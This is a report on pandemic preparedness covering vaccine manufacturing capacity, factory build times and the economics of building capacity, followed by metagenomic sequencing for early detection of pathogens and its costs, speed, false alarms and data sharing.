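Oxford's and Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccines use adenoviruses, viruses that normally cause mild infections. Scientists remove the genes the virus needs to copy itself and add a gene for a protein from the target virus. The altered virus can still enter a person's cells but cannot multiply there.

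Manufacturers therefore grow the vector in special cells that supply the missing function. They fill a tank with these cells, infect them, wait for the virus to multiply, then break the cells open and filter out the debris. Every batch begins from a seed stock, a pure and thoroughly tested supply of the virus. Anyadiegwu and colleagues say that preparing this stock is a major obstacle to speed. Oxford researchers have suggested changes that could shorten the whole manufacturing process to 45 days.

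Yields are hard to predict because the process relies on living cells. In the first quarter of 2021, AstraZeneca delivered about 30 million of the 120 million doses in its contract with the European Union, and it blamed the shortfall on low yields at a Belgian plant. Manufacturers eventually distributed more than three billion doses of the vaccine, which health workers could keep in an ordinary refrigerator.

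Production of protein vaccines such as Novavax's can take even longer to start, because developing a mammalian cell line that makes the protein takes four to six months.

### Where production gets stuck

A factory can deliver vaccine only as fast as its slowest stage allows. If it can make 100 million doses of mRNA a month but has filling lines for 40 million, it can deliver only 40 million a month.

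| Input | Why it holds up production | Advance preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Lipids and enzymes | Few firms make them at the necessary purity | Store them and approve a second supplier |
| Single-use bags and filters | Every batch uses up new ones, and many vaccines need the same types | Keep a rotating stock and agree on standard sizes |
| Filling lines | Sterile lines are slow to build and busy with other medicines | Reserve time on existing lines |
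| Quality tests | Sterility tests can take 14 days, and potency tests may need materials specific to the virus | Get regulators to accept faster tests |
| Trained staff | New workers need months of practice under strict procedures | Keep the factory in regular production |

Pfizer and BioNTech planned to supply up to 100 million doses of their COVID-19 vaccine by the end of 2020 but halved the target in November. Pfizer said scaling up the supply of raw materials had taken longer than expected. In April 2021 the Serum Institute's chief executive publicly asked the United States to lift restrictions on exports of vaccine materials.

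Pfizer and BioNTech's original vaccine contained 30 micrograms of mRNA and less than a milligram of lipids per dose, so ten billion doses would need only about 300 kilograms of mRNA and roughly eight tonnes of lipids. Governments could easily find room for this stock, but purity and shelf life are harder problems. Moderna's first vaccine used 100 micrograms of mRNA per dose, so the same amount of mRNA would make less than a third as many doses.

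Many factories also depend on another company for filling. The first doses from the Marburg plant went to a contractor in France, according to Medical Xpress (2021), and Moderna's Canadian plant relies on Novocol Pharma, but Moderna's Melbourne plant fills its own vials. A batch there yields up to four million doses and takes about 60 days from manufacture to release, according to Manufacturers' Monthly, so much of the vaccine in a newly started factory is waiting for laboratory results.

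Faster sterility tests would help, because the standard test involves watching a sample for two weeks to see whether anything grows. Newer methods can detect contamination sooner by testing for a chemical that living cells use for energy. Regulators and manufacturers need to compare these methods with the standard test before an outbreak, because few people would want to rely on an unfamiliar safety test during one.

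### How Emergent BioSolutions lost its doses

The most expensive production failure of the pandemic happened at a Baltimore plant where Emergent BioSolutions was making both Johnson & Johnson's and AstraZeneca's vaccines. In March 2021 it became known that material from the AstraZeneca vaccine had contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's, spoiling up to 15 million doses. American inspectors found poor cleaning and inadequate training. Production stopped in April and did not resume until late July.

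Congressional investigators concluded in 2022 that nearly 400 million doses' worth of vaccine had been wasted at a plant run by Emergent. The US government had supported the plant as a pandemic facility since 2012, and in 2020 it agreed to pay US$628 million, largely to reserve the company's capacity. Emergent had little experience of production on that scale at the plant, and audits in 2020 had already found weaknesses in training and contamination control.

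Producing two viral vectors in one plant is especially risky because a trace of live virus can multiply in the wrong tank. Disposable bags reduce this risk but do not remove it, since workers, air and waste still move between rooms.

### How long a factory takes to build

The table compares one converted plant with four new ones. The months run from the first public step to the last event listed.

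| Plant | Starting point | Main dates | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioNTech, Marburg | Working antibody factory | Purchase announced September 2020; first mRNA February 2021; European approval March 2021 | 6 months |
| Moderna, Harwell (UK) | New building | Plan announced June 2022; construction from April 2023; open and licensed September 2025 | 39 months |
| Moderna, Laval (Canada) | New building | Agreement August 2021; construction from November 2022; first doses September 2025 | 49 months |
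| Moderna, Melbourne (Australia) | New building | Site chosen March 2022; opened December 2024; licensed, but first doses still to come in February 2026 | More than 47 months |
| BioNTech, Kigali (Rwanda) | Container units on a new site | Construction from June 2022; first unit March 2023; still incomplete October 2025 | More than 39 months |

BioNTech could convert the Marburg site quickly because it came with suitable equipment and an experienced team of 300, both described in BioPharma-Reporter's *BioNTech acquires German manufacturing site to boost COVID-19 vaccine production* (2020). The 2020 conversion also built on earlier work by Novartis, the previous owner. According to a history published by BioNTech, Novartis began refitting the site for antibody production in 2016 and started commercial production in 2018.

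The European regulator also moved quickly, approving production 44 days after the factory began its first batch of mRNA. It already knew the vaccine, so it only had to decide whether the new site made the same product to the same standard. By then BioNTech had 400 people at Marburg, half of them on round-the-clock shifts, and expected the site to eventually make up to a billion doses a year (BioNTech, 2021). A converted factory could prepare in the same way for a vaccine still in trials, but it could not supply the public until regulators had authorised the vaccine.

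In Laval, construction took only 15 of the 49 months. Another 15 months passed between the agreement and the start of construction, and 19 between completion and the first doses, according to dates from Pharmaceutical Technology. Health Canada licensed the plant seven months after completion, and producing the doses that the Government of Canada (2025) announced on 19 September took another year.

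Melbourne had a similar wait. The Premier of Victoria's *World Leading Moderna Vaccine Facility Opens In Victoria* (2024) announced the opening on 4 December 2024, and the Victorian Government's *Population scale mRNA manufacturing* gave early 2025 as the expected start of production, subject to the regulator's approval. More than a year later, Australians were still waiting for their first locally made dose, so a factory's opening is poor evidence that it can supply vaccine.

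Reported build times also depend on the starting date. Moderna (2025) says its British site went from concept to operational readiness in under two years. But Fierce Pharma's *Moderna advances pandemic preparedness agenda with UK clearance* dates the plan to June 2022, and Pharmaceutical Technology dates the start of construction to April 2023, 29 months before the opening.

None of these new plants was an emergency project, so a government in a hurry could build one faster. But the project would still take more than 16 months if the government settled the contract immediately, built as quickly as Moderna did in Laval and went from first batch to approval as quickly as BioNTech did in Marburg. That figure allows no extra time for technicians to install and test the equipment.

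BioNTech hoped to shorten construction in Rwanda by shipping ready-made clean rooms in containers. Under the original plan, described in DW's *BioNTech builds vaccine factory in Rwanda*, the first units would arrive in late 2022 and production would begin 12 to 18 months later. The first unit arrived in March 2023, according to BioNTech, which then scheduled test batches for 2025. In October 2025, Fierce Pharma's *BioNTech's African mRNA vaccine production push gets EU funding boost* still described the plant as unfinished. Qazini's *Africa's Vaccine Future Takes Shape in Kigali* gives 2026 as the year for pilot production.

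The containers replaced only part of the work. Pharmaceutical Technology explains that the site also needed power, water, cold storage, warehouses and laboratories. BioNTech had to train people to run it. The project's purpose also changed, from COVID-19 vaccines to vaccines for diseases such as malaria and tuberculosis, so it is hard to say how much of the delay came from the technology.

### From the first dose to the ten-billionth

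Health workers gave the first COVID-19 vaccination outside a trial on 8 December 2020, six days after the UK authorised Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine. The table shows how the worldwide total then grew.

| Doses given | Approximate date | Time since first authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 24 April 2021 | Nearly 5 months |
| 2 billion | Early June 2021 | 6 months |
| 8.3 billion | 8 December 2021 | 12 months |
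| 10 billion | Late January 2022 | 14 months |

The figure for December 2021 comes from vaccination coverage reported in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022). By then 55.9% of the world had received at least one dose, 45.5% had received two and 4.3% had received a booster. The first billion doses took almost five months to administer, and the next nine billion took about nine months. Manufacturers had produced somewhat more doses than these totals, because some were in transit or storage and others expired.

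Output grew as companies converted more plants, hired contractors and improved their processes. AstraZeneca's vaccine made up a third of all doses released in 2021. BioNTech raised its target for that year from 2 billion doses in February to 2.5 billion in April. Some of the earlier growth came from a label change that let health workers draw six doses from vials originally approved for five, which increased supply by a fifth.

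Global totals don't show how unequally doses were distributed. Among the countries Watson and colleagues modelled, 68.8% of people in high-income countries had completed a vaccine course by December 2021, compared with 3.6% in low-income countries. The researchers estimated that reaching COVAX's target of 20% in every low-income country would have averted 45% more deaths there.

### How many lives earlier doses would have saved

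Barnsley and colleagues asked what would have happened if COVID-19 vaccination had begun on 20 April 2020, 100 days after the release of the virus's genetic sequence. Their model simulates infection, illness, recovery and vaccination in 180 countries. They fitted it to *excess deaths*, the number of deaths above the normal level in each country, because many countries recorded only a fraction of their COVID-19 deaths. The researchers left out China because its epidemic was unusual and its large population would have strongly influenced the result.

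In the basic scenario, every country starts vaccinating 232 days earlier than it did and then proceeds at the same pace. This averts 8.33 million deaths by the end of 2021, or 57% of the excess deaths in that period. About 4.8 million of the averted deaths are in lower-middle-income countries, many of which had vaccinated few people when the Delta variant arrived. Only 1.33 million are in high-income countries, because vaccines had already prevented most of the deaths they could have prevented there.

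The researchers then modelled better supply and delivery. They assumed that every country started vaccinating on 20 April 2020 and never ran short of doses. They also assumed that each country vaccinated at least 40% of its people in the first year and gave boosters to 40% in the second. Together these changes raise the total to 11.01 million.

Both figures assume that governments would have kept every restriction in place for as long as they did, which is unlikely once a vaccine is available. The table shows the results if governments relax restrictions sooner.

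| When restrictions end | Deaths averted by an earlier vaccine | With better supply and delivery too |
|---|---|---|
| As in reality | 8.33 million | 11.01 million |
| Gradually, with schools reopening first | 7.12 million | 10.30 million |
| Within two months of reaching a vaccination target | 5.76 million | 9.20 million |

Better supply and delivery save more lives when restrictions end early, an extra 3.4 million in the last row compared with 2.7 million in the first. The model cannot show how people would have behaved if they had known a vaccine was coming, or whether earlier vaccination would have changed how the virus evolved. CEPI paid for the work, though the researchers say they had full freedom in designing it.

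The model's most important assumption for factory planning is that vaccination would have proceeded at its historical pace. By December 2020, companies had spent months converting plants, ordering materials and making doses before they knew whether the vaccines would be approved. Starting the same campaign 232 days earlier would require doing that work 232 days earlier too. Otherwise, a country could meet the 100-day target and still save far fewer lives than estimated.

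### How much capacity a fast campaign needs

Giving two doses to 70% of the world's roughly 8.3 billion people within six months would take 11.6 billion doses, or 1.94 billion a month.

| Assumption | Monthly output needed |
|---|---|
| One dose each, no waste | 0.97 billion |
| Two doses each, no waste | 1.94 billion |
| Two doses each, 10% wasted | 2.15 billion |
| Two doses each, no waste, production starts with the campaign and release takes two months | 2.9 billion |

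The figure in the last row is higher because vaccine made in the final two months would not finish testing in time. At-risk manufacturing avoids this delay if production begins at least two months before authorisation.

Even 1.94 billion doses a month is about twice the average pace of COVID-19 vaccination between April 2021 and January 2022, and the campaign would have to reach that pace from the start. In the first six months of COVID-19 vaccination, the world gave only a little over 2 billion doses. To supply 1.94 billion doses a month at eight million doses a batch, factories would have to complete eight successful batches every day.

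Moderna's three new plants would contribute about 2% of the total. Their advertised pandemic capacity is 250 million doses a year in Harwell, 100 million in Laval and 100 to 200 million in Melbourne, or 38 to 46 million doses a month altogether. The higher Melbourne figure comes from Ward's *New vaccine facility a shot in the arm for Australians*. The world would need about 23 factories the size of Marburg at full output. Pfizer, the Serum Institute and several Chinese companies also have large plants, but many of the factories that made COVID-19 vaccines have returned to other products.

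The new plants look much more adequate when measured against national needs. At full pandemic output, Harwell could make two doses each for 70% of the British population in just under five months. Melbourne could do the same for Australia even on the lower estimate, and Laval would need about seven months for Canada. These countries would not have to wait for doses from abroad, provided they can still import lipids, filters and other materials. Countries without a plant would depend on whatever doses the plants' owners were willing to export.

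Surge figures deserve some suspicion. To reach its surge figure, the Laval factory would have to more than triple its normal output of 30 million doses a year, which would take extra shifts and a much larger supply of inputs. A buyer should ask whether the factory has ever run at that rate and how many weeks its stocks of inputs would last.

### Why companies build too little

A factory kept ready for a pandemic earns nothing in most years. In a pandemic its owner can charge only a small part of what the vaccine is worth to society, because governments negotiate prices and the public would not tolerate a company charging as much as it could. Companies therefore build far less capacity than the world would benefit from.

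Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* that the capacity to make three billion courses of COVID-19 vaccine a year was worth US$17.4 trillion, or about US$5,800 per course, when companies were selling a course for US$6 to US$40. Capacity for another billion courses would still have been worth US$576 to US$989 per course. The extra factories would have shortened the pandemic for everyone, including people who would eventually have received a vaccine anyway.

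The paper also explains that ordering doses does not ensure fast delivery, because a company can fill a large order slowly from a small factory and still receive the full price. Governments that want doses quickly have to pay for manufacturing capacity or set contract penalties for late delivery.

Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2022) applied similar reasoning in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*. They estimated from four centuries of outbreaks that pandemics cause an average loss of more than US$700 billion a year, mostly from rare, severe ones. They proposed spending US$60 billion upfront and US$5 billion a year afterwards on the factories and inputs needed to produce enough vaccine for 70% of the world's population within six months.

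Over 20 years this programme would cost US$160 billion, or US$8 billion a year. It would pay for itself if it reduced the expected loss by a little over 1%. The loss estimate is uncertain because four centuries contain few severe pandemics, but the investment would still look good if the estimate were several times too high. However, the factories would be useless if nobody could design a vaccine that works. It is harder to judge whether the capacity would still work when the pandemic came, perhaps decades after governments had paid for it.

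### Ways to keep capacity ready

*Warm capacity* is a factory kept staffed, supplied and in regular use so that it can switch to a new vaccine within days or weeks. Emma Harrington, who runs Moderna's Melbourne site, told Manufacturers' Monthly that nobody can build a plant for the next pandemic and leave it "sitting there cold". The site will make seasonal vaccines so that its 130 to 140 employees stay in practice. According to the magazine, it could produce a vaccine against a new pathogen "within months", which is slower than the days or weeks expected of warm capacity.

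This model depends on a steady customer. The UK, Canada and Australia each signed a ten-year partnership with Moderna, and the UK Government's *UK cements 10-year-partnership with Moderna in major boost for vaccines and research* presents British-made seasonal vaccines as part of the UK deal. The plants will face an uncertain market when those agreements end in the early 2030s.

Contracts that reserve capacity cost less, since the government pays for the right to use a factory that mainly serves other customers. Under an agreement described in Pandemic PACT's *BioNTech and CEPI expand partnership to strengthen Africa's mRNA vaccine ecosystem*, BioNTech would devote up to half of its Kigali capacity to emergency vaccines during an outbreak. Half of the plant's planned initial output of 50 million doses a year would provide two doses for 12.5 million people, less than 1% of Africa's population.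 Reserving a factory also doesn't ensure that it can make vaccines properly, as the US government discovered at Emergent.

Governments can start storing vaccine inputs sooner than they can build a factory. A stock of lipids, enzymes, bags and filters could be used for any vaccine made on the same platform, and it only needs to last until suppliers have expanded production. Materials have to be replaced before they expire, preferably by selling older stock to factories that will use it. The stock is of little use unless a factory has already tested those exact materials in its process.

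New plants make most sense where a region has no suitable factory to convert or keep on standby. For a country that already has a large drug industry, the evidence from Marburg supports the cheaper plan of choosing existing plants in advance, installing the missing equipment and practising the conversion.

BioNTech's Marburg plant will soon be unavailable. Demand for COVID-19 vaccines fell, and in March 2025 BioNTech announced that it would cut 250 to 350 of the site's 670 jobs, according to Eurofound. In May 2026 the company said it would make its last COVID-19 doses in Germany that year and leave production to Pfizer (Hallam 2026, *Germany*). It expected excess capacity, according to Fierce Pharma's *BioNTech to slash 1,860 jobs, exit sites in Germany and Singapore*, and looked for buyers.

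It found none for Marburg. Anadolu Ajansı's *BioNTech, Almanya ve Singapur'daki üretim tesislerini kapatıyor* reported on 28 September 2026 that the plant would stop work in early 2028. According to BioPharm International (2026), BioNTech is also closing its sites in Tübingen and Idar-Oberstein, where its laboratory tested the vaccine made in Marburg, and a factory in Singapore that it had once expected to make several hundred million doses a year. After the Marburg plant closes, a company that wanted to repeat the 2020 conversion would first have to find another plant with the right equipment and several hundred experienced workers.

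## Detecting an unknown pathogen early by sequencing

Factories cannot start making a vaccine until someone has identified the pathogen. Routine tests can miss an unexpected virus, as they did with Bundibugyo. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it could find such a virus in sewage or on nasal swabs. If the work is quick enough, health officials could learn of an outbreak before doctors see a pattern among their patients.

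### What an earlier warning is worth

Suppose 100 people have caught a new virus by the day scientists recognise it, and a vaccine arrives 98 days later. If infections double every five days and nothing slows the spread, they double 19.6 times in those 98 days, bringing the total to 100 × 2^19.6, or about 80 million. If scientists had recognised the virus five days earlier, when 50 people had caught it, the total would have been about 40 million when the vaccine arrived.

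Each further five days of warning halves the total. More generally, a warning that comes *t* days earlier divides the number of infections by 2^(*t*/*d*), where *d* is the doubling time in days. The last column of the table uses a gain of 11 days because SecureBio, an American biosecurity non-profit, hopes to cut its detection process from 14 days to three.

| Doubling time | Infections when the vaccine arrives | With 5 more days of warning | With 11 more days of warning |
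|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 79 million | 40 million | 17 million |
| 10 days | 89,000 | 63,000 | 42,000 |
| 20 days | 3,000 | 2,500 | 2,000 |

These totals are not forecasts, because real epidemics slow down, and five more days of warning would then cut the total by less than half. But an early warning also allows earlier use of measures that slow the spread before a vaccine exists, a benefit the table leaves out.

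Starting from 100 infections is optimistic. If scientists recognised the virus only after 10,000 infections, the number of infections would have doubled 6.6 more times, which takes 33 days if it doubles every five days and 66 days if it doubles every ten. A sequencing programme therefore has to detect infections while they are rare and turn samples into alerts quickly.

### From sample to alert

At a sewage works, an automatic device usually collects small amounts of wastewater over 24 hours, giving one mixed sample from everyone connected to the sewers. Programmes can also swab travellers' noses, collect waste from aircraft or use samples that hospitals have already taken from patients. A courier takes the sample to a laboratory, where technicians extract the genetic material and prepare it for a sequencing machine. The machine produces millions or billions of *reads*, each of which is the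 sequence of one short fragment.

Software compares the reads with databases of known organisms and flags the few that need a closer look, such as those from a dangerous virus. Experts then check whether each flag is correct. SecureBio (2026) now gives AI models the flagged reads, a tool for searching genetic databases and a set of written criteria. The models settle the clear cases, cutting human reviewers' work by about 80%. If a flag still looks serious, the laboratory repeats the test and tells health officials, who must decide what to do.

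The table shows how long each step can take. The sequencing times come from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, and the analysis time from *Contrastive Deep Learning for Variant Detection in Wastewater Genomic Sequencing* (2025).

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Wait for the next sampling day | 3.5 days on average with weekly sampling, under 2 days with twice-weekly sampling |
| Collect the sample | Minutes for a swab, 24 hours for mixed sewage |
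| Transport it | Hours to days, depending on distance and courier schedules |
| Prepare and sequence it | Under 24 hours for swabs and under 48 hours for wastewater, with suitable equipment |
| Analyse the reads | 1–2 hours per sample |
| Review and confirm | Quick in clear cases, several days in a disputed one |
| Decide how to respond | No agreed limit |

The whole process usually takes much longer than the sequencing itself. SecureBio's 14 days run from collecting a sample to having a result that officials can use. Its wastewater network's fastest time is seven days, from a sample on 9 March 2026 to a partner telling a local health agency on 16 March that it contained measles. SecureBio expects to save most of the time through better transport, automated preparation and faster data handling, which need little new research.

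*U.S. Genomic Surveillance* (Adalja, Cicero and colleagues, 2026) estimates that untargeted sequencing typically takes at least several days. Tests for known pathogens are faster. Most use the *polymerase chain reaction* (PCR), which copies a chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to detect. PCR is cheap and very sensitive, but scientists need to know part of the pathogen's sequence to design the test. The paper also describes an intermediate method, *hybrid capture*, in which molecular probes pull out the genetic material of a long list of pathogens before sequencing.

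Health agencies need both sequencing and PCR. Sequencing can find a new virus, and laboratories can then use PCR to look for it in thousands of samples.

### How many infections it takes to notice a virus

A laboratory can detect a virus only if enough of the reads come from it. Human viruses account for roughly one read in 10,000 in American wastewater, according to *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses* (McLaren, 2026). Most of the rest come from bacteria, many of which live in the sewers. A new virus that had infected few people would account for only a tiny fraction of the reads.

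To calculate how many reads it needs, a laboratory divides the number of viral reads that would trigger an alarm by the virus's share of all reads. If the alarm requires 100 viral reads and the virus accounts for one read in 10 million, the laboratory needs a billion reads. The virus's share rises with the number of people infected and with how much virus each sheds. Detecting an outbreak at half the size therefore takes twice as much sequencing.

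The best estimates of these shares come from *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses* (Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues), a study by the Nucleic Acid Observatory, now SecureBio's detection team. The researchers counted the reads from 11 human viruses in 481 wastewater samples, taken from three earlier studies in the United States and one in Copenhagen. They compared the counts with estimates of how many local people had each virus at the time. They then used a statistical model to predict what share of the reads each virus would make up if 1% of the population caught it in one week.

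The predicted share of reads from the COVID-19 virus was about one in 4 million using one study's data and one in 2.6 billion using another's. To collect 100 reads from the virus by the time 1% of people had caught it, a laboratory would need to sequence 430 million reads a week based on the first study, or 260 billion based on the second. The table gives the resulting yearly cost of monitoring one site, with ranges that cover the different studies.

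| Virus and method | Detection by the time 1% have caught it | Detection by the time 0.01% have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Norovirus, untargeted sequencing | US$52,200 to US$141,000 | US$141,000 to US$5.9 million |
| COVID-19 virus, untargeted sequencing | US$144,000 to US$11.8 million | US$2 million to over US$1 billion |
| COVID-19 virus, hybrid capture | US$69,100 to US$101,000 | US$69,100 to US$287,000 |

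In a city of a million people, 1% is 10,000 infections and 0.01% is 100. At these prices, using untargeted sequencing to find a virus like the one that causes COVID-19 after 100 infections would cost at least US$2 million a year for that city alone. Norovirus is cheaper to find because it spreads through faeces and is common in sewage. Hybrid capture costs even less for the viruses it targets, but it may make an unexpected virus harder to detect.

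Detecting the same virus at the 1% level cost about 80 times as much with one study's methods and sewers as with another's. Rainwater, temperature, the time waste spends in the pipes and laboratory technique may all contribute to the difference, so laboratories could gain a great deal by finding out which methods work best. The researchers had only about 3 billion RNA reads, too few for a reliable estimate for influenza, and they could not explain why hybrid capture had worked far better in one study than in another.

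Costs have since fallen. McLaren estimates that finding the COVID-19 virus in city wastewater when one person in 1,000 is infected costs about US$1,000 per sample in sequencing, excluding other laboratory work.

### Sampling travellers

Aircraft waste is a promising alternative, because travellers carry new viruses between countries and their waste doesn't pass through miles of sewer. McLaren and colleagues from the biotechnology company Ginkgo and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compared pooled aircraft waste from Boston's airport with the city's sewage. Human viruses were typically about 13 times as common in the aircraft waste, which would cut the US$1,000 sequencing cost to about US$75. But the comparison covered only four days in December 2023, and an aircraft sample contains waste from far fewer people, so it can more easily miss a rare infection.

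Nasal swabs contain even less unwanted material. SecureBio's *Investigating the Sensitivity of Pooled Swab Sampling for Pathogen Early Detection* estimates that, if 1% of people catch a virus each week, a mixed sample of 100 swabs is about 20 times as sensitive per read as city wastewater, and a sample of 400 is 485 times as sensitive. Finding enough volunteers is difficult, but about a third of 100-swab samples would include no infected person, compared with about 1% of 400-swab samples.

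Swabs cost more to collect than wastewater but less to sequence. In *Simulating Approaches to Metagenomic Pandemic Identification*, Kaufman and Rice (2024) found that, with a simulated budget of about US$1 million a year, daily swab sequencing was roughly twice as sensitive as weekly wastewater sequencing for a virus shed like SARS-CoV-2. They warn that they know many of the inputs only to within a factor of ten, so the result doesn't settle which method is better.

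### Sequencing compared with watching for sick patients

Doctors would eventually notice a new disease without sequencing, so the benefit of sequencing depends on how much sooner it would find the disease. *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* (Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues, 2026) models three systems that use metagenomic sequencing to identify the pathogen. In the first, patients' symptoms prompt the sequencing, and in the second, changes picked up by wearable sensors do. The third samples the environment continuously.

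In a model of a deployed military population, environmental sampling detected a virus like the original COVID-19 strain fastest, followed by wearable sensors. Their lead over watching for symptoms shrank when the disease spread very easily, when it made most infected people ill, or when people became infectious soon after catching it. This somewhat weakens the case for sewage sequencing, because a day of warning matters most when a disease spreads fast. Sequencing samples from hospital patients would be a good complement. Demarsh and colleagues recommend testing the technology in a limited real-world deployment.

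### What runs in 2026 and how long it took to build

*A Global Nucleic Acid Observatory for Biodefense and Planetary Health* (2021) proposed a worldwide sequencing network, and the Observatory began that year as a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It now works with university laboratories in a network called CASPER. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,206 samples that CASPER collected between December 2023 and December 2025 from 27 sites in nine states, serving 13 million people, or about 4% of Americans. The Observatory took more than four years from its founding to reach that coverage, and another few months to record the seven-day result.

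Output grew quickly once the methods worked and money was available. The two main laboratories doubled their output between the first and second quarters of 2025, according to the Nucleic Acid Observatory's *NAO Updates, July 2025* (2025). A US$17.2 million grant from the OpenAI Foundation now funds a one-year effort to reach three days.

CASPER first detected measles from a single case among more than a million people, and by March 2026 it had detected measles 21 times. But SecureBio points out that nobody has counted the cases it missed. Justen and colleagues report that CASPER's data follow the trends in PCR tests and clinical cases for COVID-19, influenza and respiratory syncytial virus. According to a review on PREreview, sequencing results for the COVID-19 virus agreed only moderately with PCR at a single site with 78 weekly samples, though the sequencing also unexpectedly detected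 H5N1 bird flu.

SecureBio also runs a swab programme in Boston, which had collected more than 16,000 swabs by March 2026. Lungfish (2026), another American project, uses metagenomic sequencing at more than 20 wastewater sites and is extending it to air samples.

The US government's programmes are much larger but mostly look for known pathogens. CDC launched its traveller programme in September 2021, and by January 2026 more than a million arriving passengers had volunteered samples (CDC, 2026). The programme also collects aircraft wastewater at four airports. CDC tests the wastewater by PCR and sequences only samples that are positive for certain pathogens, so the programme does not yet routinely search for unknown viruses. CBS News describes metagenomic sequencing of the wastewater as something for the future.

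CDC's national wastewater programme began in 2020. At its height, about 1,500 sites covered 45% of the population, and Adalja and colleagues put CDC's spending on all genomic surveillance at about US$360 million a year. Most of this was emergency COVID-19 money. Funding fell to US$155 million in the 2026 financial year, and the president requested US$70 million for 2027. According to the Washington Examiner's *CDC wastewater surveillance funding drying up*, several public health organisations asked Congress for at least US$120 million for the wastewater programme alone.

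The same budget request includes Biothreat Radar, a planned system that would use metagenomic surveillance at ports of entry and is meant to return results within 24 hours. A House committee has approved funds for it, but the Senate had not yet written its own bill when R&D World reported the vote.

The UK Health Security Agency's mSCAPE programme collects metagenomic data from hospital patients. Hospitals see people only after they fall ill, but patient samples contain far more of the virus than sewage does, and doctors can link each result to a patient's symptoms.

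### What national coverage would take

The Institute for Progress proposes a federal system for the United States that would take two to three years to build and cost up to US$100 million a year. The main parts would be:

- traveller swabs at 20 airports, for US$44 million, to detect a new respiratory virus before 0.015% of air travellers had caught it
- aircraft wastewater at six airports, for US$10 million, to detect a virus before 0.04% of travellers had caught it
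- samples from patients with respiratory illness who had tested negative for known viruses, for US$26 million

The sensitivity figures come from simulations. Two to three years is plausible because CDC already collects many of these samples and would mainly need to pay for the sequencing. But that timeline is faster than CASPER's progress so far and assumes that Congress provides the money at the start. The proposed budget is larger than the president's whole request for genomic surveillance in 2027.

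Adalja and colleagues suggest a wastewater version. A programme in Houston sequences samples for as little as US$500 each. At that price, sampling one site twice a week would cost about US$52,000 a year, and 1,000 sites would cost US$52 million. This would give broad coverage but not very early detection. McLaren estimates that US$500 of sequencing would find a virus like the one that causes COVID-19 when about one person in 500 was infected, or 2,000 people in a city of a million.

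Laboratory capacity would also have to grow. A thousand sites would send in 2,000 samples a week, about 25 times the 80 or so that SecureBio can process. At CASPER's usual depth of about a billion read pairs per sample, the laboratories would produce more data each week than CASPER released from its first two years. SecureBio has been running well below capacity because supplies for the machines are expensive, so more money could quickly raise its output. Building and staffing many more laboratories would take longer.

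### False alarms and the decision to act

A large network will raise false alarms even if errors are rare. Suppose 1,000 sites each send two samples a week, and one sample in 10,000 produces a convincing error. Officials would face about ten false alarms a year. If a pandemic virus appeared once a decade, they would face about 100 false alarms for every real one.

Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Why Metagenomic Surveillance Requires Investment in Decision-making Support, Not Just Technology* (2026) describes a false alarm from 2025. A contractor sequencing American wastewater found fragments of the COVID-19 virus alongside genetic material that looked synthetic, and reported that it could not rule out something malicious. Health officials received the report just before a holiday weekend. It was full of technical terms and left out how the sample had been collected. Experts took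 several days to establish that the material was laboratory contamination.

A real signal can also be misleading. In 2024, several American cities found H5 bird flu in their wastewater and began expensive investigations. The virus had come from milk-processing plants and farm vehicle washing, not from infected people.

The usual way to check for a false alarm is to test again, preferably with a new sample and a different laboratory. If that takes three days and infections double every five days, the number infected grows by about half. Officials can leave more disruptive measures until the result is confirmed, but use the wait for inexpensive steps that do no harm if the alarm is false, such as asking hospitals about unusual patients and designing a PCR test. Vaccine developers could also begin their two days of design work.

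Johns Hopkins also wants officials to agree in advance on how worrying each kind of result is and how to respond to it. The level of concern depends partly on location. Anthrax bacteria occur naturally in the soil around Uvalde, Texas, so finding them in the city's wastewater is not surprising, while a detection of Nipah virus in Nashville is probably a laboratory error. There are currently no standard rules for which result should trigger which response, or for who has the authority to order it.

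BioWatch, a US programme that samples city air for biological weapons, shows what can happen without such rules. After more than two decades it is still criticised for poor coordination, and state and local officials lost trust in it because of its false positives. PulseNet, the American network for tracing food poisoning, is a better model. It introduced genetic sequencing in stages, together with common methods, shared data and trained local staff. But PulseNet looks for familiar bacteria, and its officials know what to do when they find them. Nobody has that experience with an unknown virus, so new rules would need to be tested in exercises.

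### Slow data sharing

Even a correct result may not reach the people who need it. Adalja and colleagues found that the US military and CDC run largely separate systems, that some states share only part of their data with the federal government, and that some airport results do not routinely go to the nearest city. Laboratories also use different methods and report formats, which makes it hard to tell whether two cities have found the same thing.

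Adalja and colleagues regard this as a governance problem that better technology will not solve. They want the White House to decide how federal agencies share data, and the CDC to set minimum standards for any programme it funds. The Institute for Progress would require publication within 24 hours of sequencing. CASPER already publishes its reads, but in large research releases, which are less useful to a health department than a prompt phone call.

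Automatic sharing raises fair privacy concerns, because untargeted sequencing also captures human DNA and can reveal how common HIV or drug use is in a neighbourhood. The Institute for Progress proposes removing human sequences before publication. That would protect individuals but not a neighbourhood's reputation, so agencies would also need rules on how precisely they publish locations.

Adalja and colleagues recommend time limits for delivering a result and for acting on it. A health department can test whether it meets its own limits by sending a mock alert just before a holiday weekend and timing how long the alert takes to reach someone with the authority to act.

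## Stockpiles, respirators and clean indoor air

Once health officials confirm an early alert, they need a way to protect people until a vaccine is ready, which takes more than three months even on the 100-day schedule.

The RAND report *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025) notes that existing biodefence efforts focus mainly on vaccines and drugs, although respirators and clean air work against a much wider range of pathogens.

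### Vaccines and drugs held against one disease

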